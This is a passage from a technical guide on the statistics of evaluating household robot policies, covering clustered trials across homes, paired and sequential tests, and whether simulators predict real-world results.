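Most early comparisons in a ranking are informative, but later ones often repeat what is already clear. After an initial round, RoboColosseum therefore favours pairs whose result is still uncertain. The chance of choosing a pair that has already met n times is proportional to

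√(v ÷ n) − √(v ÷ (n + 1)),

where v is the estimated variance for that pair. The formula estimates how much one more comparison would reduce the uncertainty. If v is 1, a pair with four earlier comparisons gets 0.053 and a pair with 25 gets 0.004, so the system is about 14 times as likely to choose the first.

With this rule, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough to order about 90% of policy pairs the same way as the full ranking. Nguyen and colleagues needed roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly. In a separate analysis of random subsets of the data, agreement reached 95% only at about 4,755 comparisons. Some of that agreement is automatic, because those comparisons are 83% of the data used for the full ranking.

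The rule is useful for a leaderboard but awkward for estimating success rates. If it focuses on two closely matched policies, they may also get most of the trials at whichever sites are busy that week. Anyone who wants a success rate for a population of homes should fix the number of trials per home in advance.

### Weaknesses of tester-run comparisons

Testers choose tasks that interest them and that they have the objects for, and they may choose harder tasks as the robots improve. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out that the rankings therefore depend on who takes part and which tasks they choose. They add that preferences don't give the probability of success on a fixed task, which a company needs to know before it deploys a robot.

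A ranking can reveal little about how often robots succeed. Counting only pairs of trials in which exactly one robot succeeds, a robot with a 75% success rate beats one with a 50% rate by three to one. A robot with a 3% rate beats one with a 1% rate by almost the same odds. The gap in the ranking would be about equal for both pairs, even though neither robot in the second pair succeeds often enough to be usable.

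Letting testers choose their own scenes also makes it hard to tell why a policy loses. If it loses more often in one building, the reason could be the light, the camera position or the tasks that one tester likes. Atreya and colleagues recommend combining RoboArena with smaller tests that change one condition at a time.

Network delay also limits the choice of tasks. RoboArena's policies run on remote computers, and the blog post *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* warns that the delay will always be a serious issue. Atreya and colleagues found it negligible for tasks in which the objects stay still, but it would matter for a task such as catching a rolling ball.

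Careless testers make policies look more evenly matched than they are. If 20% of testers choose a winner at random, a policy that would otherwise win 75% of its comparisons will win about 70%. The order stays the same on average, but establishing it takes more comparisons. Dishonest testers could do more damage, and Atreya and colleagues have not studied how well their system resists them. Blinding may not stop a team that both tests robots and hosts a policy from favoring that policy, because the team's server would show when it was running.

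According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a post on the same blog, some of RoboArena's volunteer teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few trials. Missing evaluations would bias the ranking if testers were more likely to abandon comparisons that their own policy was losing. RoboColosseum employs full-time operators, who have less reason to favour a policy but can still be careless. In either system, organizers could have a second person score a random sample of the videos, and could also look for testers whose choices differ sharply from everyone else's.

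### Matched pairs in the kitchen test

Suppose the counter-clearing team wants to compare its policy with a rival's on the same robot. It could run six matched pairs of trials in each of the 30 homes, for a total of 180 pairs, which would use 360 of its 400 trials.

A colleague who doesn't attend the trials randomly picks the order for each pair and loads the policies as "1" and "2". In the first pair, the operators photograph the counter as the residents left it, run one policy, rebuild the mess to match the photograph and run the other. For the remaining pairs, they arrange the counter to match photographs the residents took. Neither the operators nor the people who score the videos know which policy is which. If the rival's policy worked only on its own robot, everyone could tell the policies apart, and the trials would compare robots as well as policies.

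The last 40 trials form 20 pairs in which the same policy runs twice without the operators knowing. The first and second trials should succeed about equally often. If the second trials succeed much more often, the operators may be rebuilding the scenes in an easier form.

The team then publishes all four possible outcomes of the 180 pairs. The counts below are invented.

| | Rival succeeds | Rival fails | Total |
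|---|---|---|---|
| Team's policy succeeds | 62 | 37 | 99 |
| Team's policy fails | 19 | 62 | 81 |
| Total | 81 | 99 | 180 |

The team's policy succeeded in 55% of its trials and the rival's in 45%. Because the team drew its homes and messes at random, these percentages estimate success rates in the target population, after the usual weighting by type of home. RoboArena's scores can't provide such estimates. Among the 56 pairs with exactly one success, the team's policy won 37, or 66%. Pairs from the same home are probably similar, so the margin of error is wider than if all 180 pairs came from different homes.

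If most of the 62 double failures come from counters with more than a dozen items, crowding probably makes both policies fail. The engineers can test that in their own kitchen by adding items a few at a time.

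## How many sites and how many trials

The 180 matched pairs in the kitchen test come from only 30 homes, so a margin of error that treats the pairs as independent is too narrow. The same is true for a single policy's success rate. The more the homes differ, the more the margin needs to be widened.

### Why 13 trials in one home count for less

Suppose one kitchen has a counter that the robot can't reach. The robot fails the first trial there and will fail the other 12, so the team learns nothing new about the city's kitchens from those 12. In most homes, repeat trials are only partly redundant. A dark, crowded kitchen, for example, may make failure more likely without making it certain.

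The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between sites. If ρ is 0, the robot has the same success rate in every home. If ρ is 1, it always succeeds in some homes and always fails in the others, so a second trial in the same home adds no information. For a robot that succeeds 60% of the time on average, a ρ of 0.2 means the homes' success rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points (√(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4)). Many homes would then have success rates near 40% or 80%.

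Extra trials in a home improve the estimate only for that home, so the number of homes limits what the team can learn about new homes.

### The design effect

To work out the margin of error, count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If p is the average success rate, one trial has variance p(1 − p). Two trials in the same home have covariance ρ × p(1 − p), and trials in different homes have none. The total number of successes in m trials in one home then has a variance made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

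m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With k homes, the variance of the grand total is k times as large. Dividing by the square of the number of trials, (km)², gives the variance of the overall success rate:

[p(1 − p) ÷ km] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance for km independent trials. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the whole expression. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

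### Dividing 400 trials among homes

The table is for an assumed success rate of 60% and ρ of 0.2. With 30 homes, the team runs 13 trials in each, or 390 in all.

| Homes | Trials per home | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 8.8 | 45 | ±14 points |
| 30 | 13 | 3.4 | 115 | ±9.0 points |
| 40 | 10 | 2.8 | 143 | ±8.0 points |
| 80 | 5 | 1.8 | 222 | ±6.4 points |
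| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 | ±4.8 points |

A team that ignored clustering would report a margin of 4.8 points for every plan with 400 trials, but the real margin with 10 homes is about three times that.

Running more trials in the same 10 homes hardly helps. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent trials, km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ], rises toward a limit of k ÷ ρ = 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50, so the margin never falls below about 13.6 points.

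These figures depend heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Standard deviation of homes' success rates | 10 homes | 30 homes | 40 homes | 80 homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 points | ±8.2 | ±6.2 | ±5.8 | ±5.3 |
| 0.1 | 15 points | ±10.6 | ±7.2 | ±6.6 | ±5.7 |
| 0.2 | 22 points | ±14.2 | ±9.0 | ±8.0 | ±6.4 |
| 0.4 | 31 points | ±19.6 | ±11.7 | ±10.3 | ±7.7 |

The calculation assumes that the team draws the homes independently and at random from a large population, runs the same number of trials in each, and weights every home equally. The team's sample overrepresents newer houses, and correcting for this widens the margin by about 3%. The formula also does not account for similarity between homes on the same street. The multiplier of 1.96 is too small for small numbers of homes. For 10 homes it should be about 2.26, which raises the margin from 14 points to 16.

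More homes also take more time. If travel and setup for one home take as long as c trials, the most efficient number of trials per home is √(c × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ). For example, if travel and setup take three hours and each trial takes ten minutes, including the reset, c is 18 and the most efficient number is between eight and nine. The team's plan of 30 homes with 13 trials each would take 155 hours. In that time, the team could instead visit 35 homes with eight trials each, but this would reduce the margin only from 9.0 points to 8.9. The plan is therefore close to the best the team can do in that time.

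### Estimating ρ from a pilot

Nobody knows ρ before the test, but a pilot can give a rough idea. Suppose the robot makes five attempts in each of eight homes and succeeds 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1 times, which is 60% overall. The eight success rates have a variance of 0.08. Part of that is luck, since five attempts give only a rough estimate of a home's rate. The team estimates this part in three steps:

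1. For each home, multiply the success rate by the failure rate, then by 5/4 to correct for the small number of trials. The average over the eight homes is 0.2125.
2. Divide by the five trials per home to get the variance that luck would produce, 0.0425.
3. Subtract this from 0.08. The remaining 0.0375 is the estimated variance between homes.

The estimate of ρ is then 0.0375 ÷ (0.0375 + 0.2125) = 0.15.

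This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only eight homes. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.6, so the team should plan for a value above 0.15. It should also draw the pilot homes the same way as the main sample. If it used employees' flats, which may be similar to one another, its estimate of ρ would probably be too low.

### Figure's 30 homes and other tests

Figure's Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials in 30 rented homes. If the trials were independent, the 95% margin of error on its 56% success rate would be 4.7 points. If the correlation between trials in the same home (ρ) is 0.2 and each home had 14 trials, the design effect is 3.6 and the margin grows to about 9 points, giving a range of 47% to 65%. Neither margin accounts for any bias in how Figure chose the homes.

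According to 华尔街见闻, each trial had its own starting arrangement. That makes trials in one home less alike, but the rooms and furniture stay the same. Testing three chores may also reduce the correlation, since a bed in a tight corner doesn't necessarily make towels harder to fold. Outsiders would need the results for each home to calculate the actual ρ.

The advantage from pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour holds under any plausible ρ. The policy without this pretraining succeeded in 9% of trials, 47 points less than the policy with it, and at a ρ of 0.2 the margin of error on that gap is only about 10 points. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), so favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap.

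In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) tested five household skills, such as opening drawers, in five new environments each. They ran 10 trials per environment, and the robot could retry when a language model judged that it had failed. It succeeded in 90% of trials overall and in 84–94% for individual skills. With a ρ of 0.2, the overall margin of error grows from 3.7 points to about 6. The margin for a single skill is nearly 20 points because each was tested in only five environments, so the skills may not differ. The paper plots the success rate for each environment, which lets readers see the spread.

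*OK-Robot* (2024) is close to the 10-home plan. Its robot tried to pick up and put down objects found in 10 homes, and succeeded 58.5% of the time. At a ρ of 0.2, the margin of error would be at least 14 points, however many objects the robot handled in each home.

### No failures at 20 sites

Suppose a robot makes one attempt at each of 20 randomly drawn sites and never fails. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, because p(1 − p) is zero, but the robot may still fail quite often at other sites. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of 20 successes is (1 − q)²⁰, which is still about 5% when q is 14%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

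For k sites without a failure, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3 ÷ k. The team would need 59 such sites to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

Even if the robot succeeds in all ten trials at each of the 20 sites, the safe limit remains 14% without good evidence about ρ, and a test with no failures provides no such evidence. The formula for 200 independent trials would give a limit of 1.5%. But if the robot always fails in 14% of homes and never fails in the rest, there is still a 5% chance that all 20 homes drawn are ones where it never fails, however many trials the team runs in each.

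### Intervals for small samples

The usual formula also works badly when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If the robot succeeds in 12 of 13 trials in one home, the formula gives an interval from 78% to 107%. The Wilson interval, which Jiang and colleagues use in their audit, avoids impossible values because it includes only true success rates that are compatible with the result. For the same trials, it runs from 67% to 99%.

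Badithela and colleagues point out that robotics researchers typically rely on statistical methods that are accurate only for large samples, but hardware budgets are often too small to collect samples that large.

A buyer may care only about the lower limit. The standard method, the Clopper-Pearson bound, usually sets this limit a little lower than necessary. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) revives a tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This brings the confidence to exactly the stated level, but two people with the same data will get slightly different limits.

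In one experiment, a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup faced unfamiliar objects on the table. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when none of them was red, and in 4 of 50 when another red object was in view. The lower limits on its success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%. A buyer who needs a 60% success rate could accept the robot for the first setting but not the second.

Vincent and colleagues also used simulation to check that the lower limits are correct as often as their stated confidence level implies. For each of five tasks, they estimated the true success rate from 1,000 trials, then calculated 100 lower limits from 40 trials each. Between 90 and 97 of the 100 limits were correct, depending on the task, and the expected number is 95. The observed success rate in 40 trials is higher than the true rate about half the time.

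The method requires independent trials under constant conditions, and Vincent and colleagues give fading daylight as an example of a violation. They state that the limits apply only to the environment where the trials were run. The 64.1% therefore applies only to pouring ice at that table, and 50 trials there can't give a lower limit for other people's kitchens.

To get an interval for the city, the team can treat each home as one data point. It calculates the success rate in each of the 30 homes, divides the standard deviation of these rates by √30, and multiplies by 2.05 to get the margin on either side of the mean. Homes whose trials all went the same way widen the interval, so the team doesn't have to estimate ρ.

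Another method is to resample whole sites. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, has 27,000 trials from only 704 videos. It draws videos at random with replacement, keeps all the trials from each video together, and recalculates the score for each new sample. The kitchen team can resample homes the same way a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The study doesn't do this for its smallest subgroups because too few videos contribute to them, and the same caution applies to the team's six newer houses.

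Before it sees the results, the team should commit to whether it will cluster its data and at what level, as *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2019) advises. Otherwise, it could try clustering by home, street and neighbourhood and publish the narrowest interval.

### Testing whether one policy is better

In the invented results for the 180 pairs, the team's policy succeeded in 55% of trials and the rival's in 45%. If the two policies had run in unrelated trials, the margin of error on the ten-point lead would be 10.3 points, so the rival might be just as good. A paired test uses only the 56 pairs in which exactly one policy succeeded. The team's policy succeeded in 37 of these and the rival's in 19. If both were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Pairing also reduces the margin of error to 8.0 points.

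Running both policies in every home also removes much of the clustering problem. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) gives a more general variance formula for clusters of equal size, in which the effect of ρ depends on how similar the treatments are within a cluster. The full design effect applies if each home gets only one policy. If every home gets both policies equally often, an easy home helps both and cancels out of the comparison, so the design effect falls to 1 − ρ, or 0.8.

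This works only if a difficult home is equally difficult for both policies. If one policy handles dim light well and the other doesn't, the gap between them varies from home to home. With six pairs per home and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 among the gaps, the margin rises from 8.0 to 9.8 points, just below the ten-point lead. At 0.2 the margin is 11.3 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The team should therefore calculate the gap in each home and base its interval on those 30 numbers.

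A model with site effects uses all the trials at once:

log-odds of success = overall level + effect of the policy + effect of the home.

The program treats the home effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. The team can include homes with different numbers of trials and add terms for clutter or light. The estimated policy effect compares the two policies within a given home, so the team has to average the model's predictions over the range of homes to get success rates for the whole city. With few sites, the width of the curve is also uncertain. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory jobs in which each job starts from the state the last one left, warns that uncertainty estimates that allow for clustering can be unreliable with few runs.

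### Records that the averages can't settle

Jiang and colleagues applied a paired test to claimed record scores on robot benchmarks, comparing each new score with the previous best cited in the same paper. The table shows the share of these records that were provably significant at the 5% level.

| Benchmark | Provably significant records |
|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
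| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Most papers publish only an average, which often isn't enough to run the test. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 475 of 500 trials (95%) and a new one in 485 (97%). If the new policy succeeded everywhere the old one did and in 10 more trials, it has 10 wins and no losses, which is strong evidence of an improvement. But if the two policies failed in entirely different trials, the new one has 25 wins and 15 losses, which isn't significant, even though the averages are the same.

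Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated the most and least favourable results compatible with each pair of averages. They called a record provably significant only if even the least favourable result passed the test. Some records can't pass even with the most favourable result. For example, with 50 trials per task, as on LIBERO, a lead of one or two successes is never enough. For records between these extremes, significance can't be determined from the averages alone. So although 19.8% of LIBERO records were provably significant, some of the others may be significant too.

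Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the higher shares for RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 to the smaller number of published results, which leaves larger gaps between successive records. The higher shares therefore don't make them better benchmarks in every respect. They propose that benchmarks require researchers to report the outcome of every trial, so that anyone can run the paired test.

Their own audit has a clustering problem too. For SimplerEnv, they ran 12 trials from each of 24 fixed starting arrangements and calculated confidence intervals as if all 288 trials were independent, which they acknowledge. If outcomes from the same start had a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, the margin of error on a single success rate would be about 1.8 times as wide.

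### Stopping early

If one policy wins nearly every pair in the first ten homes, the team will want to stop. But an ordinary significance test isn't valid if the team checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they are significant. If two policies are equally good and the team tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of declaring a winner is about 14%. Adding trials after a disappointing result also raises the chance of a false positive.

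Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly during an evaluation while keeping the error rate within a set limit. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP. The evaluator first sets an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the success counts determine whether to declare a winner or continue. If neither policy has a clear enough lead when the trials run out, the test ends without a winner. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

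STEP works only with success and failure. A newer method called N-SCORE, from *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), can also use progress scores. It keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair, it multiplies the total by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where scores run from 0 to 1 and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier pairs. For a 5% error rate, the evaluator declares the new policy better once the total reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each clear win multiplies the total by 1.5, so eight in a row are enough (1.5⁸ = 25.6).

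N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that use only success and failure, on data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials. Progress scores help because they can distinguish two policies even when both fail. The team has to decide in advance whether progress or success matters more.

Both methods assume that pairs are independent, but six pairs from the same kitchen are not. *HolidayFactory 1.0* notes that sequential tests also have to allow for such dependence. The kitchen team can do this by entering each home in N-SCORE as one pair of scores, the two policies' success rates there. It should visit the homes in random order, because if it visited all the flats first and stopped early, it would have compared the policies only in flats.

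Early stopping works well for finding out which policy is better. It works less well for measuring how much better, because a team that stops when the lead looks large will overestimate it on average. To estimate a policy's success rate in the city, the team should finish testing in all 30 homes.

### When to report the worst homes

A robot can average 60% across homes by succeeding in 60% of trials in every home, or by always succeeding in 60% of homes and always failing in the rest. A company might prefer the second kind of robot if it could tell beforehand which homes the robot would fail in.

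The team should report results for the worst homes as well as the mean when each customer has only one home, or when failures could hurt someone or break things. The mean is more useful to a cleaning company that sends robots to hundreds of homes and can offset a failure in one with successes in others.

The lowest observed success rate is a poor measure of the robot's true rate in its worst home, because it partly reflects bad luck. Even if the true rate were 60% in all 30 homes, there would be a 62% chance that at least one home had 4 or fewer successes in 13 trials. A model with site effects corrects for this by moving each home's estimated rate towards the average. At a ρ of 0.2, a home with 3 successes in 13 trials (23%) gets an estimate of about 32%.

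The team can publish all 30 rates and an estimate of the share of homes below a limit it set in advance. If the true success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions, with an average of 60% and a ρ of 0.2, about 11% of homes would have a true rate below 30%. To find out whether a particular home is really that difficult, the team can run ten more trials there. It should keep those trials out of the city-wide estimate, because it chose the home for its bad result.

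## When simulation can stand in for real sites

The counter-clearing team can run at most 400 trials in real homes. In a simulated kitchen it could run many thousands, start each one from exactly the same arrangement, and raise the counter a centimetre at a time while keeping everything else fixed. The team also wouldn't have to travel, reset the clutter by hand or clean up broken glass.

But simulated kitchens differ from real ones in ways that affect the robot. The software only approximates what happens when a gripper squeezes a wet glass or drags a dishcloth. Simulated sensors often lack the faults of real ones, and surfaces and lighting may differ slightly from those in the real camera images a policy learned from. A simulated kitchen also contains only what somebody thought to build, so a thousand simulated kitchens may vary less than those in 30 real homes drawn at random.

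Simulated trials can replace real ones only if they predict real results at sites that nobody used to build or tune the simulator. Realistic graphics aren't enough, because a simulation can look real without predicting real results. Matching the results from a kitchen that the engineers copied isn't enough either, because they may have adjusted the simulator until it matched.

### Robots that slid along walls

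*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested whether results in the navigation simulator Habitat predicted how well a real robot would navigate. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room in three layouts and scanned each layout with a 3D camera. They then ran nine navigation models, all trained in simulated versions of other buildings, on the same routes in the real room and in its simulated copy. Each model attempted five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 real trials and 405 simulated ones.

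The researchers first used settings close to those of a 2019 competition. Nearly all the models reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. The models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, but the real robot stopped on contact.

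Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation rose to 0.84 with sliding off and no movement error. Turning off sliding corrected a fault in the simulator. However, the researchers chose the best combination using the same nine models in the same room, so the 0.84 shows how closely they could fit the simulator to that room. The correlation may be lower in another room. The lack of movement error in the best setting is also suspicious, because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest their model of these errors may not have matched reality.

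### Finding a sofa in six homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) compared simulated results with trials in six homes that the robot had never entered. They tested three methods of finding a type of object, such as a sofa or a toilet. An end-to-end network turned camera images directly into movements. A classical method built a map and headed for the nearest unexplored area. A modular method built the same kind of map but had learned where to search for each type of object. Each method had ten trials per home, for a total of 180 trials and 45 hours. The simulated results came from a standard set of 1,093 trials in 20 other homes.

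| Method | Success in simulated homes | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular | 81% | 90% |

The three methods ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, but in simulation they performed almost equally well. Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end network's sharp drop in performance in reality to the difference between simulated and real images. The other two methods convert images into a map before deciding where to go, and the maps look much the same in simulation and reality.

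Simulation was also a poor guide to which version of the end-to-end network to use. The researchers tested four versions in one of the homes, with ten real trials each.

| Version | Success in simulated homes | Success in the real home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | 61% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 30% |

Ten trials are too few to establish the real order of the four versions, but chance can't explain a drop from 77% to zero.

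Even when the success rates were similar, the failures had different causes. The modular method failed six real trials, five of them because of depth sensor errors, which can come from reflections in mirrors and televisions. The simulated depth sensor had no errors. In simulation, most of the method's failures came from flaws in the 3D scans, such as objects too distorted to recognize. An engineer who relied on the simulation to decide what to fix would have worked mainly on problems that the real robot didn't have.

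### How SIMPLER copies a real set-up

The learned policies in both navigation studies trained in simulation, so they could have learned to exploit its quirks. VLAs usually train on recordings of real robots, so the simulator is unfamiliar to them, and they may score lower there than they would at real sites.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tried to reduce this problem with SIMPLER, also called SimplerEnv. It simulates the test set-ups of two real robots, the Google Robot and a small arm called WidowX. The researchers did not aim for an exact replica. They wanted a simulation realistic enough to show which of two policies is better, and they matched it to reality in three steps:

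1. They replayed recorded commands from the real robot in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper strayed from the recorded path. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce the error.
2. They took a frame from a real video, erased the robot and the loose objects, and used the result as a background behind the simulated ones, like a green screen in film-making.
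3. They projected photographs of real objects onto the simulated ones and recoloured the robot's arm to match real footage.

They simplified the physics, for example by giving most objects a uniform density and taking friction from typical values for the material.

Matching only some of a simulation's visuals to the real scene could be worse than matching none. In a drawer test with three policies, matching the background and drawer but not the arm produced worse errors in ranking the policies than no matching. Matching the arm as well gave the best results, but simulated and real success rates still differed by about 14 percentage points.

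The most convincing evidence for SIMPLER is a prediction that Li and colleagues made before testing it on a real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base succeeded in 0% of trials with one colouring of the robot's arm and 29% with another, while a second policy, RT-1-X, was much less sensitive to the arm's appearance. The researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X.

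### Correlation and rank violations

Li and colleagues use two measures of how well simulated and real results agree. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the results follow a straight line:

r = sum of (real − mean real) × (simulated − mean simulated) ÷ √(sum of squared real differences × sum of squared simulated differences).

The second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the rank violation is the gap between their real success rates. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, so 0 is the best possible value. It gives little weight to mix-ups between policies that are nearly equal in reality, because these may be due to chance.

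The table applies both measures to four invented policies with mean success rates of 40% in reality and 70% in simulation.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real minus mean | Simulated minus mean | Product | Largest rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 80% | 15 | 10 | 150 | 10 |
| B | 50% | 85% | 10 | 15 | 150 | 5 |
| C | 45% | 90% | 5 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| D | 10% | 25% | −30 | −45 | 1,350 | 0 |

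The products add up to 1,750, and the squared differences to 1,250 and 2,750, so

r = 1,750 ÷ √(1,250 × 2,750) = 0.94

MMRV = (10 + 5 + 10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 6.25 points, or about 0.06.

The correlation and the MMRV both look excellent, yet the simulator overstates success by 30 points on average and ranks the three better policies in reverse order. As in the RoboArena study, one very weak policy inflates the correlation. Without that policy, D, r is −1. The MMRV is low because A, B and C perform similarly in reality, so choosing C instead of A would lower the real success rate by only ten points. The MMRV can never exceed the gap between the best and worst real success rates, so it is also low whenever all the policies are weak.

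This can also happen with real data. For the three navigation methods in the six homes, r is 0.79 and the MMRV is 0, even though the simulation overstated the end-to-end network's success rate by 54 percentage points.

Li and colleagues report an average r of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056 for SIMPLER, based on six policies and three kinds of task on the Google Robot. Three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including one saved near the start. Like policy D, a barely trained model makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The evidence does come from many trials, about 1,500 real and 1,500 simulated across both robots, according to the project page for *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*.

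*AutoEval* (2025), a study of automated testing on real robots, found that the accuracy of the SIMPLER simulator depended on the policy. One policy, Open-π0, did very badly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot. So a simulator may be inaccurate for new policies even if it ranked earlier ones correctly.

### The evidence behind REALM, RoboLab and X2Real

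Three newer papers make similar claims of validity for their simulators. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) simulates 15 kinds of change to a scene, object or instruction, most of them from the classification by Gao, Belkhale and colleagues. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tests policies trained only on real recordings, so no policy can fit the simulator during training. The *X2Real Technical Report* (X Square Robot, September 2026) covers a wider range of skills, including memory, tool use and work with two arms.

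| | REALM | RoboLab | X2Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 10 | 120 | 44 |
| Policies compared with reality | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Tasks compared with reality | 7 | None individually | 8 |
| Real trials | Nearly 800 | None of its own; uses RoboArena's scores | Not stated with the result |
| Reported agreement | Strong correlation (p < 0.001) | Same order of policies; r = 0.68 | r = 0.84 for progress, 0.74 for success |

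REALM has the most direct evidence of the three, but its real trials covered only five of the 15 kinds of change. All five were visual or required different movements, so the trials didn't test how well REALM predicts the effect of a reworded instruction. The trials also took place at a single laboratory set-up, which was new to the policies, but the researchers had built the simulated scene to resemble it.

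*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), from a separate group, partly fills this gap by comparing three simulators with 1,115 real trials of five policies on nine tabletop tasks. The table includes the Spearman correlation, which applies the Pearson formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores.

| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
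|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

When the researchers compared four kinds of change, unfamiliar objects did the most harm in reality and visual changes did the least. REALM was also the only simulator to reproduce both results, which matters to a team that wants to know what to fix.

The comparison may be unfair to SIMPLER, because the real trials used neither of the robots it simulates. The real rankings are also uncertain, because each policy had only about 45 real trials for each kind of change, giving a margin of error of up to 15 points. Errors in the real ranking can make even a perfect simulator look inaccurate.

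RoboLab's evidence supports only its ranking of policies. Yang and colleagues compared four policies' success rates in RoboLab with their scores in RoboArena, the network of physical tests described earlier, and found the same order in both. Chance alone would produce that match only once in 24 times. The match is also encouraging because RoboArena's testers choose their own scenes, so RoboLab isn't a copy of one test site. But the comparison can't validate RoboLab's success rates. The best policy, π0.5, completed 28% of its simulated trials, and nobody ran the same 120 tasks on a real robot to check that figure. The comparison also can't validate RoboLab's detailed findings, such as that moving the wrist camera harms π0.5 more than moving the external one.

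X2Real's correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real performance was calculated across tasks instead of policies. X Square Robot trained one policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on real data and ran it on eight tasks in a simulated copy of ManipArena's green booth. Tasks that were hard for the policy in reality also tended to be hard in simulation, but this doesn't show whether better policies would score higher in X2Real. Eight tasks are also too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval around the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.97.

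X Square Robot also examined individual trials and found large mismatches between simulation and reality. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation, where a failed first attempt could fold the glasses' legs and leave the policy in a situation it couldn't handle. Success rates were closer for putting a spoon in a bowl, at 100% in real trials and 80% in simulation. But the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one usually needed repeated attempts, including ten in one trial. With a shorter time limit, the simulated success rate might have been far lower.

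Some researchers pool policies and tasks to get more data points. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, because rankings of only four methods on one task are unstable. Pooling makes the estimate steadier but harder to interpret, since a high correlation may mainly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Anyone using the simulator to choose a policy should also check the order of the policies within each task.

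### Deciding what simulation can replace

The evidence a simulator needs depends on how the team will use it. The trial numbers below are for the counter-clearing team.

| Use | What the simulator must have done | Real trials still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Reproduced failures that the team has already seen on the real robot | About 40 for each suspected weakness |
| Screening policies | Ordered similar policies correctly at real sites that nobody used to build or tune it | About 240 to check the order, then matched pairs in homes for the finalists |
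| Supporting a claim about homes | Predicted which homes are easy and which are hard | The full sample of 390 trials in 30 homes |

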